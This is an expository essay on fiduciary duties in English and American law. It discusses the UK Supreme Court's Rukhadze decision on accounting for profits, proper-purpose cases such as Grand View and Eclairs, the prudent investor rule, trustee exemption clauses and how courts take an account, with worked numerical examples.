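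*Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) applied the same reasoning to company directors. Regal owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that the directors guarantee the rent personally or that the subsidiary have £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors would not give guarantees and concluded that Regal could afford only £2,000, so four of them bought 500 shares each at £1. Buyers soon took over both companies, and each of the four made a profit of about £1,402. Regal sued under its new owners, and the House of Lords made the four hand over their profits, although they had acted in good faith and Regal could not have bought the shares itself. The company's solicitor had also bought 500 shares, but kept his profit because the board had agreed to his purchase. The chairman owed nothing because he had bought no shares for himself.

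The new owners had agreed to the price of the shares and, through Regal, got part of it back, which looks like a windfall. The directors could have prevented this by asking Regal's shareholders for approval before the sale. The directors apparently held most of the shares, so they could have passed the vote themselves.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is harder on the fiduciary. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. The trustees' solicitor, Tom Boardman, learned through his work for them that the company's assets were worth much more than its shares. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more shares, so Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought almost all the others with their own money, took control and sold parts of the business. The trust gained about £47,000 on its shares and the two men about £75,000 on theirs. Another beneficiary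 sued for his part of their profit.

The House of Lords ruled for him by three votes to two, because the two men had used information and an opportunity they had obtained while acting for the trust. Two of the three trustees had gone along with the purchases, but the trustees had not given fully informed consent. Lord Upjohn, whose test for a conflict of interest English judges now use, dissented. He saw no real possibility of conflict, since one trustee had said he would not have considered buying the shares under any circumstances. The trial judge had allowed the two men their expenses and a "liberal" payment for their work and skill, and the House of Lords left that in place.

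American courts can be more lenient when the principal could not have taken the opportunity. In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court let a director keep a mobile phone licence he had bought for his own business, partly because the company whose board he sat on could not have afforded it. English directors cannot use this argument, because section 175 of the Companies Act 2006 makes it "immaterial whether the company could take advantage" of the opportunity.

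### The diverted business in Rukhadze

Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a Georgian billionaire known as Badri, died unexpectedly in February 2008. He had held much of his wealth through other people and obscure structures, and former associates and governments soon claimed it. His family needed someone to find and defend the assets. Salford Capital Partners, an investment firm owned by Eugene Jaffe, started this work while still negotiating a contract. Irakli Rukhadze, Igor Alexeev and Ben Marson did much of it. Rukhadze was a Salford director until 2009 and stayed with the business afterwards, while Alexeev and Marson worked for an associated partnership called Revoker.

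Relations between Jaffe and the three men broke down. According to the trial judge, Cockerill (2022), a letter of April 2011 warned that anyone on the Revoker team who made a personal arrangement with the family would have to account for the benefit. By then the three men were planning their own firm and had been disparaging Jaffe to the family. They left in May 2011, continued the same work at the family's request and signed a contract in October 2012. It promised them annual fees, plus a large lump sum once they had recovered more than $500 million net, which they did in 2016. After a further dispute, the family paid them in 2018.

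Jaffe's side claimed $263 million. The defendants argued that they owed almost nothing or, failing that, that the court should reduce the sum by about 60%. Cockerill found that they had made a net profit of $179 million. She let them keep 25% of it for their exceptional effort and skill and the risks they had taken, and ordered them to pay the remaining $134 million with interest. She did not decide whether Salford would have won the contract if they had stayed loyal, because that question is irrelevant under *Regal*.

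In the UK Supreme Court, the defendants argued that fiduciaries should give up only the profits they would not have made but for their breach of duty. Courts use this "but for" test to work out damages. For example, if a motorist hits a pedestrian at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone, the court asks whether the injury would still have happened at 30.

The defendants offered two versions of what would have happened without their breach:

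- They could have resigned before doing anything disloyal. The family would have hired them anyway and they would have made the same money, so they owed nothing.
- Cockerill had found that, without a breach, they and Salford would most likely have agreed to split the profits equally. On that basis they owed only half.

The court sat with seven justices because the defendants asked it to depart from *Regal* and *Boardman*. In March 2025 all seven dismissed the appeal, but they gave four different sets of reasons.

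### What the fiduciary does wrong

Lord Briggs, with three justices agreeing, saw accounting for profits as a standing duty that comes with the position and arises as soon as the fiduciary receives the money. If the fiduciary did nothing wrong in making the profit, the wrong lies in keeping it. *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule* (Wilde, 2025) draws on Lord Burrows's comparison of the duty, on this view, to a debt. Someone who owes £1,000 has to pay it, and a court does not ask what would have happened if he had behaved differently.

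On this approach, the profit must still come from the position. Lord Briggs would ask whether it owed its existence "to a significant extent" to property, information or some other advantage that the fiduciary had because of the role. A profit also counts if it came from something the no-conflict rule required the fiduciary to avoid altogether. The court looks at what actually happened and ignores what might have happened.

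A Singapore case, *UVJ v UVH* (2020), shows when the link is too weak for the duty to apply. Three brothers were executors of an estate with tiny stakes in three companies, and were also paid directors of those companies. They wrongly used the estate's votes to support their own reappointment. The majority shareholders would have reappointed them anyway, so the court let them keep their pay. Lord Briggs agreed with the result, but thought the facts were enough to show that the estate's votes had played no significant part.

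Lord Leggatt thought the name "profit rule" misleading, because there is nothing wrong with making a profit. In his view, the duty forbids fiduciaries from using the principal's property, information or opportunities for themselves without consent. He borrowed an old comparison with a fruit tree, whose fruit belongs to the tree's owner. He would treat information as the principal's property in a dispute between principal and fiduciary if only the principal may decide how the fiduciary uses it, even though information is not property in every sense.

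This view explains well why the duty survives resignation. Once Rukhadze had left, he no longer made decisions for Salford, so self-interest could not distort them. But the opportunity to work for the family still belonged to Salford, and he was no freer to take it than to take Salford's other property. The same reasoning fits *Boardman*, where the solicitor, once he bought shares, had the same interest as the trust in making the company more valuable.

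Lord Leggatt also thought that the law already contained a "but for" test, and that the defendants had misapplied it. A court should identify the breach and then imagine the facts changed only as much as is needed to remove it. The defendants were free to resign, so in the imagined case they still resign, but they do not take the family's business and make none of the $179 million. A defendant cannot escape this result by arguing that the principal would have consented if asked. Fiduciaries have no duty to ask for consent to a private deal, so the breach is doing the deal rather than failing to ask.

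The disagreement could decide a case like *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005). Two sisters and a hotel manager bought a hotel and agreed to split any resale profit equally. The sisters put in £1 million, and the manager said he was putting in £500,000 in cash. Most of this was actually a secret commission of £369,000 from the seller. The trial judge found that the sisters would still have invested if they had known the truth, but would have given him a smaller share of the profit. The Court of Appeal made him hand over his whole share. Lord Leggatt called that result irrational, because the sisters had lost only the difference between the two shares, and thought the manager should probably have given up just the commission. Lord Briggs read the judgment as ruling out only "but for" causation, which is consistent with his own view.

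Lord Burrows took a position between the two. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, he agreed with Lord Leggatt that an order to hand over profits is a remedy for a breach of duty, so the breach has to cause the profit. But he would not consider whether the defendant could have made the same profit lawfully. He read *Regal* and *Boardman* as taking this approach and thought that both principle and policy supported it. Lady Rose preferred to leave any change to Parliament, which had recently put the rules for company directors into the Companies Act.

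Lord Leggatt gives the clearer account of which profits count, because his test requires something that belonged to the principal. Lord Briggs's standing duty is also hard to reconcile with the 25% allowance. If the whole profit belongs to the principal from the start, it is unclear why a judge may give a quarter of it to the fiduciary. Lord Leggatt made this objection, according to *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal. However, the standing duty is simpler for a principal bringing a claim, who may not need to prove an earlier breach.

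### Whether the rule is too harsh

David Wilde, a law professor at Reading, argues that the majority answered the wrong question. The defendants said they could have resigned earlier, which was a lawful plan they never followed. Wilde calls this a "hypothetically could have" defence and agrees that the court should reject it. Someone who bruises a partner cannot deny causing the bruise by saying the partner would have agreed to it. But he considers the argument for paying half a genuine "but for" argument, because it rested on a finding about what would probably have happened. He thinks the majority rejected it without considering it separately, and that the defendants should arguably have paid only 50%, with no allowance.

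The defendants would then have kept about $90 million, compared with about $45 million under the actual award. Lord Leggatt answers that the equal split would have been their reward for staying and earning the money for Salford. Wilde replies that they could have resigned and then negotiated a share with Salford, and that if they had remained loyal they might not have resigned. He accepts that the judge's finding was about the defendants staying.

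Wilde also thinks that losing $90 million is enough of a deterrent, since the rule is meant to remove an unauthorised gain and not to impose a penalty. The sums suggest otherwise. Suppose a fiduciary expects $89.5 million if he stays loyal and $179 million if he takes the business. If the court would always leave him with $89.5 million, he would lose nothing by being caught and double his money if he was not. Under the actual award, he would be left with $44.75 million if caught. Disloyalty would then be a bad bet only if the chance of having to pay were more than two-thirds:

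179 − 134.25*q* < 89.5, so *q* > 0.67

Here *q* is the chance that a court makes him pay. Without any allowance, the threshold would fall to one-half. Legal costs and damage to his reputation would lower it further. The defendants' estimated costs for the second phase of the trial alone were about £20 million. Still, the calculation supports Lord Briggs's position, because disloyal fiduciaries have a reason to take the risk if they are left with what they would have earned by being loyal.

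Lord Leggatt does not accept that deterrence can justify taking profits that a breach did not cause. He asks why, if it could, fiduciaries should not have to pay three times their profit. But taking the whole profit once is easier to defend than taking a multiple, because it removes the fiduciary's gain from the disloyal venture without also taking money earned elsewhere.

The charge of harshness is more persuasive when the fiduciary is honest. In *Regal* and *Boardman*, the defendants acted in good faith and had to risk their own money to make profits for their principals that the principals could not otherwise have made. Langbein and another critic, Gareth Jones, saw no benefit in discouraging such conduct. Lord Leggatt thought that a challenge to the two decisions on such facts would deserve serious consideration, but *Rukhadze* had none of those features. Lord Briggs responds that the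 rule exists to make fiduciaries ask the principal first. If the principal refuses, they can leave and wait until any business they start no longer depends on what they gained from the role.

Asking first would have been easy in *Regal* but harder in *Boardman*, where every trustee had to understand and agree. In cases like *Boardman*, much of the protection against injustice comes from the allowance for work and skill. A judge can let the fiduciary keep part of the profit in return for effort, skill and perhaps the risk to his own capital, but there is no formula and the fiduciary has no right to any particular share. Lord Briggs regarded this uncertainty as useful, because someone tempted to be disloyal cannot count on an allowance. *Accounting for Profits* supports the result in *Rukhadze* but criticises Lord Briggs's argument as unconvincing and the basis of the allowance as "opaque".

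Lord Burrows also found the uncertainty unsatisfactory, and thought that judges should not ordinarily grant an allowance for a deliberate or cynical breach. On that view, it is doubtful whether the *Rukhadze* defendants deserved 25%, since they had resigned in bad faith to take the business. The justices did not have to decide, because Jaffe's side had been refused permission to appeal on the point. Giving honest fiduciaries a generous allowance, and disloyal ones little or none, would meet most of the complaint about harshness without weakening the deterrent against deliberate disloyalty.

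Wilde's other criticism is harder to answer. Lord Briggs himself described causation in this wider sense as "protean", meaning that it changes shape, and said that it is not a condition in every case. That doesn't much help a former director decide how long to wait before approaching an old client. Lord Briggs said that the court could not safely set a more precise test on the facts of this case.

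### Who owns the gain if the fiduciary is insolvent

Under English law, a fiduciary holds an unauthorised profit on constructive trust, which is a trust the law imposes regardless of anyone's intention. The fiduciary has legal title to the money, but it belongs in equity to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives it. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers bribes and secret commissions in *FHR European Ventures LLP v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014). Cedar had advised the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while secretly taking €10 million from the seller, and the court held that the commission belonged to the buyers.

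Ownership matters most when the fiduciary cannot pay everyone. Suppose an insolvent fiduciary has £150,000, of which £100,000 is an unauthorised profit, and owes £300,000 to other unsecured creditors. If the principal only had a claim for £100,000, total claims would be £400,000 and each creditor would receive 37.5p in the pound, so the principal would get £37,500. Under a constructive trust, the principal owns the £100,000 and takes all of it. The other creditors share the remaining £50,000 and receive less than 17p in the pound.

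This is hard on innocent creditors, particularly if the profit came from an outsider and the principal lost no money. The usual answer is that the fiduciary should never have had the money to offer them. American courts are more cautious and generally see a constructive trust as a remedy that a judge orders. In *In re Omegas Group* (1994), a federal appeals court refused to let a claimant use one to take assets out of a bankrupt company when no court had declared the trust before the bankruptcy.

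A constructive trust also lets the principal follow the gain into whatever the fiduciary buys with it. In *Attorney General for Hong Kong v Reid* (1994), a Hong Kong prosecutor had bought houses in New Zealand with bribes. The Privy Council held that the houses belonged in equity to the Hong Kong government to the extent that bribes had paid for them, so the government would benefit from any rise in their value. If they had fallen in value, Reid would have owed the difference. This works only if the principal can trace the money. If the fiduciary has spent it on holidays, the trust has nothing to attach to, and the principal has to claim alongside the other creditors.

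## Authority, proper purpose and care

The strict rules on conflicts and profits apply only to a fiduciary who has something to gain or who owes a duty to someone else. A fiduciary in neither position can do just as much damage. A legal agent may exceed the principal's instructions, a trustee may use a power for a purpose the settlor never intended, and either may be careless. Courts test authority, proper purpose and care separately, and an act that passes one test can fail another.

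### Authority

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, to decide what a legal agent may do. An agent has authority to do what the principal has asked and to take the steps necessary to achieve it. This authority depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would think the principal wanted, given the principal's words, conduct and known aims.

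Suppose a woman who is moving abroad tells a friend to sell her car "for whatever you can get". He can advertise it and let buyers test-drive it, although she mentioned neither, but he cannot swap it for a boat. He also cannot accept a first offer of £500 for a car he knows is worth £8,000, even though her words literally allow it, because he knows she wants a reasonable price. If he can't tell what she wants, he should ask her.

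Limits on authority do not always protect the principal against outsiders. If the owner's own conduct led a buyer to reasonably believe that the friend could make the deal, the deal may bind her under the doctrine of apparent authority. She would then have to claim her loss from the friend.

A trustee's powers come mainly from the trust deed. Judges interpret the deed by working out what the settlor meant, based objectively on its wording and the circumstances at the time. The Privy Council's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), an appeal from Bermuda, shows how far a widely worded power extends. YC Wang and YT Wang, the brothers who built the Taiwanese conglomerate Formosa Plastics Group, set up two trusts on the same day in 2001. One was for their children and later descendants. The other, misleadingly called the Wang Family Trust, was for the good of the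 business and of society, and no family member could benefit from it.

Under the first deed, the trustee could add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as a possible beneficiary. In 2005 it added the second trust's trustee, excluded all the descendants and transferred the whole fund. The fund's shares were worth about $90 million in 2001 and about $560 million by the time of the Bermuda appeal. Four of the trustee company's five directors were children of the founders, so they were apparently giving up their own chance of a share.

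YC Wang's eldest son sued in 2018. He argued, among other things, that the trustee of a trust with no human beneficiaries could not be a "person" under this power. The Privy Council disagreed, because the deed defined the word to include anyone acting in a fiduciary capacity. The trustee had therefore stayed within the wording of its power.

### Proper purpose

The trustee still lost, because it had used the power for the wrong purpose. Lawyers used to call this "fraud on a power", though a fiduciary can break the rule without acting dishonestly. A court first works out objectively why the settlor gave the power, then finds as a fact what the fiduciary was trying to do with it.

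The trustee argued that such broad wording showed that the founders intended to give it the widest possible discretion, especially as the deed called its discretions "absolute and unfettered". But the judges read the deed as a whole, and it named only descendants as beneficiaries, during the trust's hundred-year life and at its end. The founders had also created the second trust on the same day and put a much larger block of shares into it shortly afterwards, which suggested that they had deliberately divided their wealth between family and society. The judges concluded that the power existed to further the interests of one or more of the family beneficiaries. The wide wording was still useful because the trustee might want to add a beneficiary's spouse or stepchild, or a charity to which a beneficiary felt a moral obligation.

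The founders had approved of the transfer in 2005, when they thought their children would inherit plenty anyway and no longer needed a trust to give them an interest in the company's success. The Privy Council accepted that trustees can consider a settlor's later wishes when deciding how to use a power, but those wishes cannot change what the power is for. This limit applied even though the money had been the founders' own, because they had given it away in a deed labelled irrevocable and their descendants had rights under it. The trustee could have asked a court for guidance before making such a major decision, but did not. The judges unanimously held the use of the power void, according to Serle Court's *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd & Another (Respondents) v Wong* (2022), a note from a barristers' chambers involved in the case.

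The same rule binds company directors. The UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) concerned a struggling London-listed company whose directors believed that two shareholders, who together held 39% of the shares, were secretly working together to take control cheaply. The company sent the two shareholders formal questions about their interests and any agreements between them. They denied any agreement, and the directors reasonably disbelieved them. The company's articles allowed the board to suspend the voting rights of shareholders who gave false answers. The board suspended theirs six days before a general meeting at which they were expected to defeat several of its resolutions.

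The board had the authority to do this, and nobody challenged its good faith. But the trial judge found that four of the six directors who gave evidence had mainly wanted to get the resolutions passed. The UK Supreme Court held that the power existed to get the information, to protect the company while the information was missing and to penalise shareholders for withholding it. Using the power might influence a vote, but that was not one of its purposes. The Court of Appeal had seen no reason to protect shareholders who could have recovered their votes by telling the truth. Lord Sumption replied that directors might reasonably but wrongly disbelieve an honest answer. Other shareholders who agreed with the two would also lose the support of the two's votes.

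Directors often make a decision for several purposes, some proper and some not. English courts have generally asked which purpose was the main one. Lord Sumption preferred to ask whether the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. If so, he saw no injustice in letting the decision stand.

The two tests could have led to different results in *Eclairs*. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the directors would have imposed the same restrictions for proper reasons, but the company had not argued this in time. Only Lord Hodge fully supported Lord Sumption's test, and the other three justices left the question open. The test is easier to justify in principle, but it would encourage boards to find respectable reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lord Sumption limited that risk by counting only purposes the directors actually had in mind at the time.

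A court does not have to accept what fiduciaries say about their purposes. In *Howard Smith Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974), four directors testified that they had issued new shares only because the company needed capital. The trial judge found that the need was not yet critical and that the company normally borrowed when it needed money. He concluded that their main aim was to reduce the combined holding of two shareholders who opposed a takeover from a majority to a minority, and the Privy Council upheld his decision.

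### Care and the prudent investor rule

A fiduciary who has the power to act and uses it for the right purpose must also use it competently. Sitkoff explains that the standard is objective and that industry practice helps define it. A trustee who does her honest best still breaches the duty if a prudent person would have done better. Special skills raise the standard, so a bank that advertises its investment expertise has to invest like an expert. The Cayman Islands case *Lemos v Coutts (Cayman) Ltd* similarly holds a paid professional trustee to the judgement expected of people who claim such skills.

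American trust law applies the duty of care to investments through the prudent investor rule. The main text is the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted in some form. Under older law, courts judged each investment separately and treated some kinds as too speculative for any trust. Under the Act, they consider whether the whole portfolio's balance of risk and return suits the trust. A trustee can therefore prudently buy a risky share as a small part of a large fund, and can breach the duty by holding only safe bonds if inflation will erode a young beneficiary's capital.

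The trustee must normally diversify. The reason is mathematical. Suppose the annual return on each of *n* shares has a standard deviation of *σ*, a measure of how widely it varies, and any two shares have a correlation of *ρ*. A fund divided equally among them has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If *σ* is 40% and *ρ* is 0.25, the standard deviation is 40% for one share and about 21% for a fund of 25. If all the shares have the same expected return, the fund has that return too, and a trustee who buys only one share takes extra risk for no extra expected return. The Act allows exceptions for special circumstances, such as a family business that the trust exists to keep.

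Costs must also be reasonable. If $1 million grows at 5% a year for thirty years, it becomes about $4.3 million. An extra fee of one percentage point a year reduces that to about $3.2 million.

A trustee also has to keep checking investments after choosing them. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that pension fiduciaries under ERISA have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones. An employee may therefore have a claim over recent failures to monitor a fund even if it is too late to sue over its original selection.

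Trustees who lack the skill or time to invest can delegate the work, which older law largely prohibited. They must take care in choosing the manager, setting the terms and reviewing performance. If they do, the Act protects them from liability for the manager's mistakes. The manager also owes the trust a duty of care. In England, the Trustee Act 2000 gives trustees similar duties to diversify, review investments and supervise managers.

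### Judging the process and not the result

Suppose two trustees each manage $1 million for a child who will need the money in fifteen years. The first takes advice, puts 70% into a cheap global share fund and 30% into government bonds, and records her reasons. Over the next year, the shares fall by 20% and the bonds by 5%, leaving the trust with $845,000. The second puts everything into a mining company that a friend recommended, without reading anything about it. The shares rise by 40%, leaving the trust with $1.4 million.

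The first trustee is not liable for the loss of $155,000, because a prudent person with the same information could have made the same choices. The second breached his duty when he bought the shares. Since the trust has lost nothing, he probably owes no damages, but the child's representative could ask a court to remove him before a similar purchase causes a loss.

Judging the two trustees by results would sometimes penalise the wrong one. Say the first portfolio loses money in one year out of four, and the mining share in one year out of two. If trustees had to pay for any losing year, the careful trustee would be liable a quarter of the time, while the careless one would escape liability half the time.

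Courts therefore try to avoid hindsight. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires them to judge a decision by the facts and circumstances at the time the trustee made it. In practice they look at the trustee's notes, the advice available and what other competent trustees were doing at the time. In *Futter v Futter*, which the UK's highest court decided together with *Pitt v Holt* in 2013, trustees had paid out money after solicitors wrongly told them that no capital gains tax would result. The court did not accept inadequate deliberation as a ground for undoing the payments, because the trustees had taken advice that appeared competent.

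A beneficiary must also prove that the carelessness caused a loss. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), a bank managed a family trust for about sixty years. It misunderstood its investment powers, took no legal advice about them and failed to review the portfolio regularly. The beneficiary, Miss Nestle, received about £269,000 and argued that proper management would have produced more than £1 million. The English Court of Appeal criticised the bank but rejected her claim, because she could not prove that a trustee who was prudent by the standards of the time would have done better.

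This approach protects careful trustees, but a file of professional reports can make a decision look prudent even if the trustee never read them. And as *Nestle* shows, a beneficiary may be unable to prove what a better process would have achieved, particularly after several decades.

### Why company directors have more freedom

American courts rarely apply the same scrutiny to company directors. Bruner (2013), in *Is the Corporate Director's Duty of Care a "Fiduciary" Duty?*, explains that Delaware law states an ordinary duty of care and then largely cancels it through the business judgment rule. This rule presumes that directors without a conflict of interest were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. A shareholder can overcome this presumption by proving that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves,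 but investors long assumed that such claims could not succeed.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent in agreeing to sell it for $55 a share, even though the market price was about $38. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chairman, without reading the merger agreement or obtaining a valuation.

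The decision alarmed companies and disrupted the market for directors' liability insurance. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation statute, which lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most have done so. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders tried to argue that failures of oversight were bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court required "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight for such a claim. Bruner concludes that directors without a conflict now face virtually no risk of paying damages, much as before 1985. He would abolish that liability openly, because the present complicated rules and exceptions encourage pointless lawsuits.

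The main argument for leniency is that shareholders want companies to take risks. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of bringing in $250 million and a 40% chance of bringing in nothing. The expected profit is $50 million, so investors with shares in many companies would want each board to take such chances. But a director might stand to earn a $1 million bonus if the project succeeded and face a one-in-twenty chance of being ordered to pay $50 million if it failed. Her expected bonus would be $600,000 and her expected liability would be $1 million (0.4 × 0.05 × $50 million), so she would vote against the project.

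*A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms* (Rhee, 2026) extends this argument to other kinds of business. In American law, legal agents must meet the standard of a reasonable agent. Partners are liable only for gross negligence or worse, and company directors only for gross negligence in how they reach a decision. Rhee argues that the standard should be more lenient if the work is more complex, the manager faces greater risks, the owners can diversify, and those who monitor the manager are more remote.

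The last factor is surprising, since owners who cannot watch a manager would seem to need stricter rules. Rhee argues that monitoring also helps managers do their job, so managers who go without it are more likely to make mistakes and will want a lower standard to compensate. This is hard to square with trusts, where trustees must meet the ordinary standard of prudence even when the beneficiary is a small child who cannot monitor them. The ability to diversify explains the contrast better, because a family trust is often most of what a beneficiary has, while a shareholder can spread investments across many companies.

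The argument about risk is also weaker against a rule like the one in *Van Gorkom*. The Trans Union directors could have met it without being timid, by reading the merger agreement and finding out what the company was worth, which would have cost little compared with the sale price. Shareholders can sell their shares, but the share price may have fallen by the time they discover a careless decision. Bruner's worry about vague standards and wasteful litigation is a better reason to exclude damages than the need for bold directors. Even with an exemption from damages, a court can block a careless deal before it closes.

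### Whether care is a fiduciary duty

American lawyers usually call both loyalty and care fiduciary duties. English lawyers generally reserve the term for loyalty, following Lord Justice Millett in the Court of Appeal's *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996). In that case, a solicitor acted for both a couple buying a £73,000 house and the building society lending them £59,000. The society wanted to know about any other borrowing. The solicitor knew that the couple would give their bank a second mortgage for an existing debt of £3,350, but he overlooked this and reported no other borrowing. The couple defaulted, and the house sold for a little under £53,000.

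The solicitor admitted negligence but argued that his mistake had caused no loss, because lenders in the booming market of 1988 were so eager for business that the society would have made the loan anyway. The society replied that he had committed a breach of trust or fiduciary duty, so it did not have to prove that it would have refused the loan. Two judges agreed and ordered him to repay the loan, less what the society had recovered.

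The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal. Millett wrote that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not unfaithful. The solicitor had been careless but not disloyal, so the society still had to prove that his carelessness caused its loss. Whether a duty is fiduciary also affects the remedy. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, but does not make that duty enforceable as a fiduciary duty. A careless director therefore normally owes compensation for the company's loss, while a disloyal one may have to hand over a profit or return property.

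Bruner thinks using one label for both duties has done some harm in America. It tempts judges to enforce care as aggressively as loyalty, and it helps people who argue that if companies can waive care, they should be able to waive loyalty. He accepts that changing the terminology may not be urgent. The English distinction seems sensible for remedies, because a careless fiduciary usually has no gain to hand over and the main question is how much harm the carelessness did.

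### How far the terms can reduce the duties

Most fiduciary duties are default rules that the parties can change. A deed can give a trustee wider powers, relax the standard of care (for example by letting the trustee keep all the money in a family company), or leave the duty in place but excuse the trustee from paying for a breach. The proper purpose rule still applies to wide powers. In *Grand View*, the trustee accepted that the rule applied even to its "absolute and unfettered" discretion.

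The leading English decision on exemption clauses is the Court of Appeal's *Armitage v Nurse & Ors* (1997). Paula Armitage was seventeen when trustees took over farmland for her in 1984. They paid a company owned by her mother and grandmother to farm it. In 1987 they sold it for £299,000, £175,000 less than its 1984 valuation, although her mother's neighbouring share of the family land had risen in value. Paula alleged that the trustees had failed to supervise the company or investigate why her land had lost value. The trust deed excused them from any loss not caused by their "own actual fraud".

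Millett held that the clause was valid and covered even gross negligence. He accepted that a trust cannot exist without an "irreducible core of obligations", but held that this core consists of honesty and good faith, not skill or care. Paula's allegations were consistent with honest incompetence, so the clause defeated them.

The core is wider than it may sound, because trustees can be dishonest even if they gain nothing. They are dishonest if they do something that they know is against the beneficiaries' interests, or do not care whether it is. Trustees who take a chance because they expect the clause to protect them are acting recklessly and lose its protection. The clause also would not have protected a trustee who bought the land himself, because Paula could have reclaimed it without alleging any loss.

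Millett acknowledged a widespread view that such clauses had gone too far, particularly for paid trustees who would never exclude liability for negligence in their other professional work, but he thought any change was for Parliament. Jersey had already banned clauses that excuse gross negligence, but Parliament has not done so. The Privy Council later treated *Armitage* as an accurate statement of English law, according to Law Journals' *Spread Trustee Company Ltd v Hutcheson & ors*, a summary of a 2011 appeal from Guernsey. Such a clause can therefore protect a professional trustee in England who charges for expertise and fails to use it. American law is somewhat stricter. Under the Uniform Trust Code, an exemption clause that the trustee drafted is presumed invalid unless the trustee proves that it was fair and that the settlor knew what it meant.

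Sitkoff's account of why some duties are mandatory predicts a higher mandatory minimum in trusts and legal agency than in companies. Outsiders cannot use a public register to find out that a private trust exists or what kind of relationship it is, and the people it protects are often less sophisticated than investors. Delaware law fits this prediction, since it lets companies remove directors' liability for carelessness. English law fits less well, because section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts a director from liability to the company for negligence, while a family trustee can be exempted from liability even for gross negligence.

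## The duty to keep accounts and give information

A beneficiary can rarely prove disloyalty or carelessness without knowing what the trustee did with the money, and the trustee usually has the only full set of records. Fiduciaries therefore have a duty to account, which means they must keep and report records, and justify and pay over what is due. A beneficiary can enforce this duty without first proving that anything went wrong.

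### What a fiduciary must record and report

Section 810 of the Uniform Trust Code requires trustees to keep adequate records and to keep trust property separate from their own. Where feasible, records kept by someone other than the trustee or a beneficiary, such as a bank or broker, must also show the trust's interest in the property. The official comment, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, explains that the trustee's own books are not enough because the risk of mistake or theft is too serious. An AI agent's log of its payments would have the same weakness if the agent could edit it.

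Section 813 requires a trustee to give contact details to the qualified beneficiaries within 60 days of accepting the role. These are roughly the people eligible for money now and those next in line. At least once a year, the trustee must send a report to everyone who may currently receive money, and to any other beneficiary who asks. The report lists the trust's assets, debts, receipts and payments, the trustee's own pay and, if feasible, the assets' market values. Tax returns and brokerage statements may serve as the report if they are complete and clear. Beneficiaries can also ask for other information and for a copy of the whole trust deed.

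An annual report comes too late to stop a bad sale, so a trustee may have to warn beneficiaries before selling land, a family business or anything else that is hard to value or replace. The trustee need not warn them if doing so would cause serious harm, for example by driving away the only genuine buyer. Beneficiaries can waive their right to reports, but the trustee remains liable for whatever the reports would have revealed.

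Legal agents have similar duties under section 8.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Unless the principal agrees otherwise, they must not make the principal's property look like their own or mix it with anyone else's, and they must keep and present accounts of what they receive and pay out. Florida's power of attorney statute requires a record of every receipt, payment and transaction.

### How a court takes an account

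A beneficiary dissatisfied with the trustee's figures can ask a court to take an account. In England, the court first decides whether to order one. The trustee then presents the account, the beneficiary lists objections, and the judge rules on each and restates the balance. The court decides separately whether to order payment.

Suppose a trustee manages a shop, the flat above it and £50,000 in cash for his niece. After a year he presents the account shown in the first column of figures, and the trust's bank account does hold £41,000.

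| Entry | Trustee's account | After her objections | If she also proves wilful default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Rent from the shop | £18,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| Rent from the flat | £0 | £0 | £8,000 |
| Roof repair | −£9,000 | −£9,000 | −£9,000 |
| Consultancy fee | −£6,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Paid to the niece | −£12,000 | −£12,000 | −£12,000 |
| **Balance** | **£41,000** | **£53,000** | **£61,000** |

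The niece objects to two entries. The tenant's bank statements show that he paid £24,000 in rent, so she can prove that the trustee received £6,000 more than he reported. The £6,000 consultancy fee went to the trustee's wife, and he cannot show that she did anything for the trust. The judge strikes out the fee, treating the money as if it had never left the fund. The trustee must pay in £12,000 to cover the unreported rent and the fee. Lawyers say the niece has "surcharged" the rent and "falsified" the fee, although falsifying an entry does not mean proving that it was dishonest.

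She also thinks that another builder would have repaired the roof for £7,000. That objection fails because an ordinary account, known as an account in common form, covers only what the trustee actually received and spent. For the same reason, she cannot use it to complain that the flat stood empty because he never advertised it. She would need an account on the footing of wilful default, which also charges the trustee with what he would have received but for his default (LexisNexis, *Account on the footing of wilful default*, 2021). If she proves that he could have let the flat for £8,000, he owes £20,000 in total. The no-profit rule also requires him to hand over any unauthorised profit that comes to light.

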